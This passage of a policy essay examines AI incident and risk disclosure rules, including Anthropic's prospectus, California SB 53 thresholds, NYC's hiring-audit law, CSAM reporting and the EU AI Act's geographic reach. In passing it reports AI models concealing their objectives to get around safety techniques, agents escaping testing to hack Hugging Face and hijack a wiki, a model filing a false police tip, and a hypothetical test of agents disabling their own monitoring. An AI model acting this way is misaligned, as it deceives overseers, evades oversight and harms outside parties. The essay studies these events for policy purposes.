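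The rule also has no materiality test. Before Dodd-Frank, mine owners decided which safety information their investors would care about. In an article on Mondaq, a coal industry trade magazine complains that the new requirements took this discretion away. They did, and this may be a large part of why the rule worked, since a company can dispute whether a citation matters to shareholders much more easily than whether it received one.

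An equivalent rule for AI would be harder to write. Mine inspectors visit every mine and produce a record that the owner doesn't control. No government agency inspects AI developers this way, so a developer's annual report could only give the developer's own account.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Investors first got a detailed account of Anthropic's risks in 2026. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI filed for its own IPO within the same two weeks. *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) reported that OpenAI then ruled out going public that year. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26.

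The section on risks runs to 69,800 words. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares it with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's first share sale. It includes some admissions that would be surprising from any other kind of company:

- The company's most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons.
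- Its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", in a passage that ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes.
- The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure their alignment may decline.
- The insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

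*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the last two, along with the filing's warnings about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its models, and the two sides are still in court. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) describes another warning, about copyright. In the filing, Anthropic defends the use of copyrighted works to train AI as fair use but warns investors that it could be liable.

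The length of a company's list of risks is a poor measure of its candor. If a company leaves out a risk and the shares then fall, investors can sue over the omission, whereas an extra warning has almost no downside. Good lawyers would therefore probably write a long list whether or not the company is dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and mostly treating alignment as an ordinary business problem. Journalists found the filing extreme compared with other prospectuses, while Mowshowitz found it mild compared with what Anthropic says elsewhere, so they can both be right.

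The filing avoids the mistake that cost Unisys $4 million, because it admits that people have already got around the safeguards. But that admission doesn't include the number of failures or describe anyone they hurt, so a researcher trying to measure AI harm would learn from it only that the safeguards have failed at least once.

### A test for shareholders and a test for everyone else

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that Anthropic's prospectus covers harms only as potential costs to the company. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he helped compile. It mentions overreliance on AI once and doesn't mention deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they let software do the work.

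Some of his examples are unfair to Anthropic. He cites people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills eroded, and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. None of these cases appears to involve Anthropic's products, so there was no reason for the company to tell its shareholders about them. His general argument is still correct, and a little arithmetic shows why. The cost that matters to an investor is roughly:

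expected cost to the company = probability × harm to other people × share of that harm the company ends up paying for

Suppose a chatbot's bad financial advice costs a million users $100 each, or $100 million in total. Few people will sue over $100, and most may never find out that the advice was bad. If the company bears 1 percent of the loss, it pays $1 million. Now suppose a security failure costs business customers $20 million, but they sue and take their business elsewhere, which costs the company $100 million, more than the customers themselves lost. A prospectus written for investors should devote far more space to the second event, although the first did five times as much harm to the public.

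A large company can also do a lot of harm before the cost matters to its investors. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11 percent, or about $1.8 billion in adjusted operating profit. A wrongful death case that cost the company $10 million would take about half a percent of that profit. The SEC's staff have warned companies against relying on percentages alone, and a single death could be material if it threatened sales of the whole product, though investors would then hear about it because of the threat to sales.

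The SEC's standard rule on lawsuits widens the gap. A company doesn't have to list a case that is mainly a claim for damages if the amount is no more than 10 percent of its current assets, which are mostly cash and assets it expects to turn into cash within a year. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's figures. If most of that counts as current assets, the cutoff is around $13 billion. Families suing over a death, or a small business whose network an AI agent had damaged, would rarely claim close to that much. Other rules could still require the company to disclose a smaller case that investors would care about.

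The state AI laws leave this gap open because their catastrophe threshold also excludes small harms. ABC News illustrated its article on the filing with a July 2026 case in which Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation. A false tip could be disastrous for the person it accuses, but it is unlikely to affect a share price and falls far below the catastrophe threshold.

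Securities filings capture one kind of harm that the state laws miss. Copyright disputes, lost contracts and customer lawsuits can be material to investors without injuring anyone, so they appear in a prospectus but never in a safety incident report. A statement in a prospectus also carries more weight than the same statement in a blog post, because a court can punish a company for a misleading prospectus.

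As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic has further obligations that most listed companies don't. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the company must report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti complains that its reports so far describe effort rather than results, and proposes adding a "Public Risk Statement" to accompany the prospectus, which would cover who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

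If Anthropic chose what to include, the statement would have the same weakness as a materiality test, because the company would decide which harms were worth mentioning. Congress instead gave mine owners a list of safety events they had to report, whether or not they thought their investors would care.

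## How do AI companies change their behavior when they must report?

California's frontier AI law has been in force for eleven months, so much of what people say about how AI developers respond to mandatory reporting is prediction. Most of the observed evidence comes from New York City's law on hiring software and the federal duty to report child sexual abuse material.

### Predicted: testing less

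Arnold and Llerena argue that companies have an incentive to skip risk assessments, or do them badly, if they must report a risk only when they assess it and the law sets no minimum for the assessment. California's rule on internal use has this form, because large developers must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk that they make.

Suppose a developer is considering testing whether its internal agents can switch off their own monitoring. If the test shows that they can, the developer has to tell the state, and the result may later be used in a lawsuit. If the developer skips the test, its summary is shorter and still truthful. California can fine a developer for a missing summary or a false statement, but not for skipping a test, unless the developer promised that test in its published safety framework.

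That exception gives developers an incentive to promise less. As Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out, the law holds companies to their own commitments. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to test for ten specific abilities. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed these frameworks must be among the choices California faces as it implements the law.

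Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for assessments, so that a company gains nothing by skipping one. They also favor reports on a regular schedule, which METR has argued would reduce the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch. A fixed list of tests would go out of date quickly, and some companies would do only what was on it. Arnold and Llerena would let agencies revise the requirements, which helps more with outdated tests than with companies that do only the minimum.

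Nobody appears to have documented a developer canceling a test because of a reporting law. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since a canceled test leaves no public trace. Developers also have good reasons to keep testing. For example, customers ask about safety, and accidents are costly. Anthropic and OpenAI still publish some unflattering results.

### Predicted: staying under the threshold

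Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a worry that the law creates a "regulatory cliff". Companies might keep their models just below 10²⁶ computing operations, or organize themselves to stay under $500 million in revenue.

California's definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the computing limit, so a developer can't stay under it by releasing a model at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then training it further. But the definition seems to count each model separately. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model, then another 1.5 × 10²⁵ on each of two specialized versions. The total, 11 × 10²⁵, is over the limit, but each version comes to only 9.5 × 10²⁵.

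Another possibility is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. The text is unclear on whether the compute used to train the larger model counts toward the smaller one's total. If it doesn't, the main beneficiary would be a company that distilled another company's model, since a company that trained the larger model itself would already be a frontier developer.

The revenue limit is harder to avoid by splitting up a company, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. But a developer could stay under the limit by licensing its model to an independent company that sells it to the public and keeps most of the money. A fast-growing developer could also delay the extra duties, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. If its revenue rises from $300 million to $2 billion in one year, the duties don't apply until the next.

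Legislators have moved this threshold far more than any company is known to have. In July 2025, according to a California Assembly analysis, a committee added a revenue limit of $100 million to spare startups. The final law set it at $500 million, which exempted every developer with revenue between those amounts from the duties on large developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that some American bills have used the cost of computing as a threshold instead. A company could fall below such a threshold just because chips got cheaper.

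There is no documented case of a developer deliberately staying below either threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the computing threshold. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, although they were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models in US government tests. DeepSeek was already training with much less computing before California passed its law, so this is a gap in coverage rather than evidence of avoidance.

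The biggest developers have little reason to stay under the reporting thresholds, since releasing a noticeably weaker model would hurt them far more than reporting would. The incentive is stronger for a company with $480 million in revenue, or for one whose researchers can match last year's best model with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders could look for a cluster of models just under the computing threshold, much as economists did with small listed companies, but developers rarely publish their computing totals. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the thresholds still make sense.

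### Observed: deciding that the law does not apply

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law relies on publicity and other laws against discrimination to make employers choose better tools, and doesn't itself prohibit biased ones.

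The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further.

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for employers' audits and notices as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices across 391 employers, including 14 audits and 12 notices from the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city.

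Even that rate, about 5 percent for audits, is probably too high for ordinary employers. The study drew its sample at random from a list of 511 employers. The researchers had added employers to that list from a pilot study, which found audits from 14 employers. If all 14 were on the list, about 11 would have ended up in the sample, and they could account for more than half of the 18 audits.

It is tempting to conclude that the other 95 percent broke the law, but Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can tell. An employer without a posted audit might:

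- not use this kind of software
- use it without knowing about the law
- still be looking for an auditor
- have posted the audit where nobody could find it
- have paid for an audit and decided not to post it
- have decided that its software falls outside the law

An employer with no visible notice might have sent one to candidates by email or post. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

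The city's rules make it easy for an employer to decide that it isn't covered. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives an automated résumé score 40 percent of the weight, an interview 35 percent and a written test 25 percent, the law applies. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer applies, even though the same software scores the same people. A job applicant can't see the weights. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some were no doubt right.

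One company said that it did not use such tools for New York City jobs, in order to comply with the city's disclosure duty, but did use them elsewhere, where the duty did not apply. Applicants in the city therefore avoided the software, while those elsewhere were still subject to it and got no audit.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted, only nine were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Wright and colleagues report that auditors told Groves and colleagues, in *Auditing Work* (2024), that many tools on the market, possibly most, violate the 0.8 rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken its audit down before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two categories. Selective posting would produce this pattern, but that employer may have stopped using the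 tool, and employers with fair tools may be more willing to pay for audits.

Breaking the disclosure law would also make financial sense, and a lawyer might reasonably tell a client that it is the safer choice. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. Posting a ratio of 0.7 gives evidence to anyone suing the employer for discrimination, and such a lawsuit could cost much more than the fine.

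Few audits had been posted even a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every public one and had 44 reports by early November 2024.

### One violation or seventeen?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the hiring law mainly in response to complaints. In testimony to the City Council, DCWP said it had not received many and would continue its "education-first approach". An applicant can complain about a missing audit only if they know that the employer used a covered tool.

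DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, which called the enforcement "ineffective" and found another reason for the shortage of complaints. When state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. The department had found one problem in 32 posted bias audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The employers' conduct was identical in both reviews, so a rise from one to 17 would not be evidence that employers were getting worse.

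DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. It also has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

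It isn't clear whether this has led to any cases under Local Law 144. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May, *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with its own complaint portal. Neither would change the weighting rule that lets employers exempt themselves from Local Law 144.

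### Observed: a million reports from Amazon

Companies can also report too much. Federal law requires online services to report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) once they become aware of it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that makes them available to police. The law penalizes companies that knowingly fail to report, which encourages them to file when in doubt.

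NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon submitted 380,000 of the 485,000 reports from the first half of 2025, and none of Amazon's involved an AI-generated image. When the New York Times published the 485,000 figure, it described a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

In January 2026, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, blamed much of the confusion on a checkbox labeled "Generative AI". A company might check it because a user had made an abusive image with AI, a user had asked for one, or the company had found an old photograph in its training data. A press release for a Senate bill cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading, before a Bloomberg investigation revealed that Amazon was scanning training data.

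Even the description "old photographs in training data" was mostly wrong. Amazon was comparing files with hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A loose matching standard catches cropped or altered copies, but it also flags innocent files. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) reported that, according to an Amazon spokesperson, the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" on purpose.

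In April, Amazon (2026) gave the results of its human review in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley. It had confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 detections it reported in 2025 and retracted the other 99.6 percent as false positives.

The reports were close to useless for catching offenders. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* notes that they contained no actionable information about offenders or victims. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its hash, and that it had learned about the false positives only that month. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it wouldn't have enough information to make the reports actionable. After its review, Amazon gave NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed material, which could help get that material taken down.

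The full-year figures for 2025 don't support Pfefferkorn's January conclusion that reports of AI-generated abuse material were very rare. Excluding Amazon's reports, about 400,000 AI-linked reports remain. NCMEC says that more than 182,000 involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated material. A separate NCMEC breakdown lists just over 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing it, which suggests that most of the 182,000 were attempts to make it.

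Some of the growth must also come from more use and better detection. MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material* cites an estimate that OpenAI filed about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as in the same period of 2024. More dangerous users alone are unlikely to explain an increase that large in one year.

Frontier developers could respond to incident laws in the same way, though this is a prediction. A developer worried about being fined for not reporting an incident could forward every alert from its automated monitors. One advantage of the narrow definition of a critical safety incident is that it makes this less likely.

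### Partly observed: better reporting and monitoring

The child-protection data also contain evidence of improvement. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended mandatory reporting to the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. In 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158 percent and reports of trafficking by 323 percent. NCMEC believes the new figures are closer to the true scale of trafficking. Trafficking almost certainly didn't quadruple in a year, so companies must have started to look for cases, or pass them on, because the law required them to report. Most of these companies are ordinary online platforms, so it is an inference that AI developers would respond the same way.

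Some AI companies also began filing more useful reports. NCMEC named 12 companies that filed more than half of their 2025 reports without enough information to determine where the offense occurred, including Amazon AI Services, xAI, Invoke AI and the company behind Character.AI. NCMEC saw significant improvement from Amazon AI Services, xAI and Grindr in early 2026, before it published the list, so the list can't have caused the improvement. NCMEC also complains privately to companies whose reports consistently lack substance, which may have contributed, and Amazon may have been responding to bad press in January.

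It is harder to find anything that frontier developers do only because of the new state laws. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. California then wrote its law around what companies were already doing. Outside testing by METR and the British government has depended on the companies' consent, and Illinois won't require audits until 2028. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring in 2026, but the obvious explanation is that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

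The laws may still prevent companies from backing out of their commitments. Before 2026, a developer could abandon its framework whenever it became inconvenient. Now a large developer that breaks its own commitments risks a fine of up to $1 million in California. This effect is probably modest, and it is almost impossible to observe because nobody knows which commitments companies would otherwise have dropped. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

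A better test will come when smaller developers pass $500 million in revenue. If a company that has never published a framework publishes a detailed one that year, the law will be much of the reason.

### Do candid companies get more scrutiny?

Arnold and Llerena argue that when disclosure is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Amazon, for example, chose to scan its training data and then faced a press investigation, a senator's letter and a place on NCMEC's list. A developer that never scanned its data would have had nothing to report and no bad headlines. However, much of the criticism was about the poor quality of Amazon's reports, and Amazon could have avoided that criticism by checking a sample of the matches before sending them.

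OpenAI is a less clear example. After it described the July attack in detail, state attorneys general subpoenaed it and California sued. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and an attack on another company would have drawn legal scrutiny even if OpenAI had said very little.

Wright and colleagues cite an economic argument that companies report only when doing so costs less than withholding. In simplified form, a company that cares only about money will report if:

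cost of reporting < chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $500,000 in legal work and lost business. The maximum fine for not reporting is $1 million, and the developer thinks it has a 20 percent chance of getting caught. The expected fine is $200,000, so not reporting is cheaper. Reporting becomes cheaper if the chance of getting caught rises above 50 percent, or if a cover-up would cost the company much more than the fine.

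Mandatory reporting is supposed to keep companies from being penalized for disclosing problems, by making every company report. But a company that reports honestly will still stand out if the requirement doesn't cover its competitors or if nobody catches those that don't file.

Secrecy also reduces the penalty for reporting. Because the states keep incident reports confidential, a developer that reports ten incidents will look no worse to the public than one that hides ten, but it won't get public credit for its honesty either.

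## What goes unseen because of where it happens?

A developer that reports every incident the law covers may still tell governments very little about incidents affecting most of its users. The EU, California, New York and Illinois together have about 6 percent of the world's population. Whether their governments learn of an AI incident elsewhere depends on how each law treats the incident's location.

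Geography can limit a disclosure law in four ways. The law may cover only companies in certain places, only systems offered there, or only harm that happens there. It may also restrict which governments and people can see the reports. A law can be broad in one of these respects and narrow in another.

### The four limits in California and the EU

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
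|---|---|---|---|
| Where must the company be? | No condition in the text | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| Where must it offer the system? | No condition; unreleased models count | In the EU | In the EU |
| Where must the harm occur? | No condition | No condition in the text | In a member state |
| Who sees the report? | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which may pass it to other California bodies and the federal government | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Authorities of that member state, or the AI Office for some systems; the Commission is notified |

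*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) isn't limited to frontier developers that are based or do business in California. The US Constitution limits a state's power over companies with no connection to it, and a developer in Hangzhou with no American office could probably ignore a fine. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California.

The harm can happen anywhere too. A cyberattack by an AI agent that kills 60 people in Nairobi counts the same as one that kills 60 people in Sacramento. However, developers don't have to name the country in an incident report. A developer would probably mention Nairobi when describing the incident, but the state's anonymized yearly summary doesn't have to break incidents down by country.

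Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act covers any provider that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is. It also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use their AI systems' output. The Act can therefore cover a Kenyan company whose software writes letters to customers in Germany, even if the company has no office in Europe.

Whether Article 55 covers harm outside Europe is less clear. The incident clause, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and doesn't mention where they happen. But another clause requires providers to assess risks "at Union level", and the Act's definition of systemic risk, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires a significant impact on the EU market. A developer could argue that the reporting duty has the same geographic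 limit. The wording favors the broader reading, because legislators included "at Union level" in the duty to assess risks but not in the duty to report incidents.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported to the authorities of the member states "where that incident occurred". It therefore designates no authority to receive a report of an incident that occurred in Kenya.

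When a provider doesn't know exactly where an incident happened, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses the business location of the deployer (the organization using the system) instead. Suppose a hiring tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, and its provider can't tell where they live. If a German company used the tool, Germany's regulator gets the report even if every applicant was Kenyan, but no European regulator gets it if the company was Kenyan.

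### A patient in Nairobi

In an invented case, a woman in Nairobi asks a chatbot, in Swahili, whether she can take two medicines together. The chatbot wrongly tells her she can, and she spends two weeks in the hospital. The chatbot's developer is a large American company that sells it in Kenya and the EU. Its model is above both the California and EU computing thresholds.

Cal OES would not learn of this injury because the harm is not severe enough. One injury is far below the catastrophe threshold, and bad medical advice probably isn't a loss of control. The injury would be missing from California's record even if the patient were in Fresno.

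Article 73 doesn't require a report either. A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, and even if this one were, the incident happened outside the EU.

The AI Office in Brussels has the best chance of hearing about the patient, through Article 55. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems counts a condition that requires hospitalization as serious harm to health, and the AI Office might well apply the same standard. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice have 15 days to report serious harm to health and 10 to report a death. Their initial report must describe the harm and the victims, but it isn't specifically required to name the country.

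But the developer might decide that an injury in Kenya is outside the Act. It may also never learn of the injury, because the patient's doctor may not know that she consulted a chatbot. If the developer later stopped selling in Europe, it would have no duty to tell the AI Office about patients in Kenya.

Neither law requires anyone to tell Kenya's government about this case. SB 53 allows Cal OES and the state attorney general to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. One possible exception is that a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That authority can be any police or public safety agency "with jurisdiction", which could mean the Kenyan police if an attack were under way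 in Nairobi.

The patient could also report to California, since the law accepts reports from any "member of the public," including people who live outside the state. But Cal OES must review developers' reports, while reviewing the public's is optional, and her report wouldn't meet the definition anyway.

### When an escaped agent crosses a border

The July attack on Hugging Face has forced the European Commission to decide how far the AI Act reaches. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

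It is disputed whether the Act applies, because both companies were testing their models and the Act exempts research and testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). But an anonymous Commission official said that although the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a lab.

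Scannell makes the stronger argument about what legislators intended in 2024. The text gives the Commission some support, because the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions" and an agent loose on the internet has reached the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it doesn't easily cover an accident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

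On the official's reasoning, whether the AI Act can be enforced also depends on where the victims are. Hugging Face operates globally, and the attack affected customers in the EU. If the agents had instead broken into a Kenyan hospital group with no European customers, OpenAI's failure to contain them would have been the same and the consequences might have been worse, but by the official's reasoning the Act would not have been enforceable.

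In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the Commission's questions, which include how many incidents there were and where the EU was affected. If the companies give a worldwide count, the Commission can compare it with the roughly 80 incidents in California's complaint against OpenAI, though the public may not see that count.

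The German wiki case shows how little the public sees even when an incident happens in Europe. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the dormant wiki its agents had hijacked. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Commission didn't say when the report arrived or which provision it came under. Readers in Germany therefore know that a report exists, but they can't tell whether OpenAI filed it on time. Hennis also doubts that the incident met the legal definition of a serious incident, since nobody was hurt and filling a wiki with agents' chatter hardly counts as serious damage to property.

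OpenAI may have filed the report out of caution. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the company was already under pressure to disclose more. A count of EU reports could therefore include events that the law didn't require companies to report, while leaving out the hospitalization of a patient in Nairobi.

### Models that anyone can download

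All of this depends on the developer being able to see how its model is used. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has access to the conversations. But if it publishes the model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer, and the developer may never know who these users are or what country they live in.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses, unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or fall under the Act's rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. That last exception would cover many open chatbots. The exemption also applies to AI systems, while Article 55 requires incident reporting for general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid that duty just by releasing the model under an open-source license.

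Small developers may be covered by the AI Act without realizing it. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who post their work on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face may be liable under the Act, despite the exemption for scientific research. A small university group is unlikely to be monitoring how others use its model.

The duty to report also does little good if the developer doesn't know about the incident. Under the code of practice, developers report what they know, and act legal notes that they aren't required to know what they can't find out. Hennis mentions one of the code's suggestions for learning more, which is to monitor public forums, social media and software repositories for signs of how people use a model. This could catch a popular tool for generating fake nude images, but it would miss the patient in Nairobi if a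 local clinic were running the chatbot on its own computer.

SB 53 has a different gap, which involves models altered by someone other than their developer. Suppose a stranger in another country retrains a published frontier model to remove its safeguards, then uses it in an attack. The stranger probably isn't a frontier developer under the law, because the definition depends on how much computing power they used, and retraining takes relatively little. The original developer must report incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, but the law doesn't make clear whether an altered model still counts as one of them. An attack that killed more than 50 people would become public anyway. For smaller incidents, there may be nobody who is both required to report them and knows enough to do so.

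### China's reports to the state

Like the EU and the American states, China collects reports about AI. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers that discover illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The measures have no computing threshold, so they can apply to small companies that the American laws leave out.

Separate national rules on cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. They apply to networks in general, so they cover AI services in the same way as bank websites. Most operators must report a sufficiently serious incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information, to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. Both deadlines are much shorter than New York's 72 hours.

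China sets strict reporting deadlines but appears to publish very little of what it collects. Neither set of rules gives the public access to individual reports. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, does publish lists of generative AI services that have registered with it, and it counted 302 by the end of 2024. The public can use these lists to find out which chatbots the state has allowed on the market, but not what went wrong with them.

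Even if China published the number of reports, it would be a poor measure of harm, because illegal content there includes political speech that would be lawful in most democracies. A rise could mean that chatbots had become more dangerous or that users had asked more questions about Tiananmen Square. China's measures on generative AI also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover a chatbot that a Chinese company offers only abroad, so regulators in China would know no more than those in California about a patient in Nairobi who uses it.

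### Countries and languages missing from the public record

News coverage also depends on place, although it could fill some of these gaps because journalists can report a harm whether or not a particular law covers it. Agarwal and Nene examined AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies that held 905 entries in May 2024. AIAAIC records countries, which the AI Incident Database did not.

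| Country | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% |
| China | 53 | 5.9% |
| India | 21 | 2.3% |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% |

The United States had about 20 times as many entries as India with less than a quarter of the population, or roughly 85 times as many per person. This ratio is not a reliable measure of how much more likely Americans are to suffer harm from AI. Some of the difference is probably real, because American companies build many of the systems and Americans adopted them early. But the country field mixes where an incident originated with where it had its main effects, so an American product that harmed people in India could be listed under the United States. A repository that depends on media coverage and volunteers will also miss a great deal of what happens in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali.

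The opposite mistake is to treat a country without entries as safe. Abraham and colleagues named their first phase "no evidenced occurrence" for this reason, meaning that nobody has recorded an incident of that type, which may only reflect weak detection and reporting. For self-driving cars, they could check news coverage against California's mandatory reports, but no such record exists for chatbots in Kenya.

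Companies' own monitoring can have the same problem. In an invented example, a million English speakers and a million Swahili speakers use a chatbot, and 1,000 people in each group show signs of planning suicide. If the company's classifier raises no false alarms but detects 90 percent of the cases in English and 45 percent in Swahili, the company will count 900 English speakers and 450 Swahili speakers. Swahili speakers will appear half as likely to be in danger, so the company might spend less on protecting them.

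Outsiders can't check how well chatbot companies' monitoring works in each language, because none of the frontier AI laws requires companies to publish this. The closest requirement is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms publish how many people moderate content in each of the EU's official languages. In its first report, in late 2023, X (formerly Twitter) listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German, 52 for French and one each for Dutch and Polish.

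These figures don't capture all of X's moderation, because software does much of it and a moderator listed under English may read other languages too. Still, X had little reason to advertise that it had one Dutch-language moderator for a country of 18 million people, and this became public because the law required a breakdown by language. The law requires this only for the languages of EU member states, so X doesn't have to report whether it has 50 moderators who read Swahili or none. The same would presumably be true of AI monitoring if the EU copied this rule for chatbots.

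### Moving to where the rule stops

The gaps described so far come from where people live. Companies can also move an activity to a place or time that a rule doesn't cover, as some American power companies may have done with their emissions. Economists have studied whether companies do this across borders, and the evidence of evasion is mixed.

The EU and Canada require oil, gas and mining companies to publish what they pay to foreign governments, to make it harder for officials to steal the money. *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment Policies Abroad* (Rauter, 2020) compared companies covered by these rules with competitors that weren't. Relative to those competitors, the covered companies paid host governments more, as the rules' supporters had hoped, but invested less abroad and obtained fewer extraction licenses. The fall in investment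 was larger in corrupt countries.

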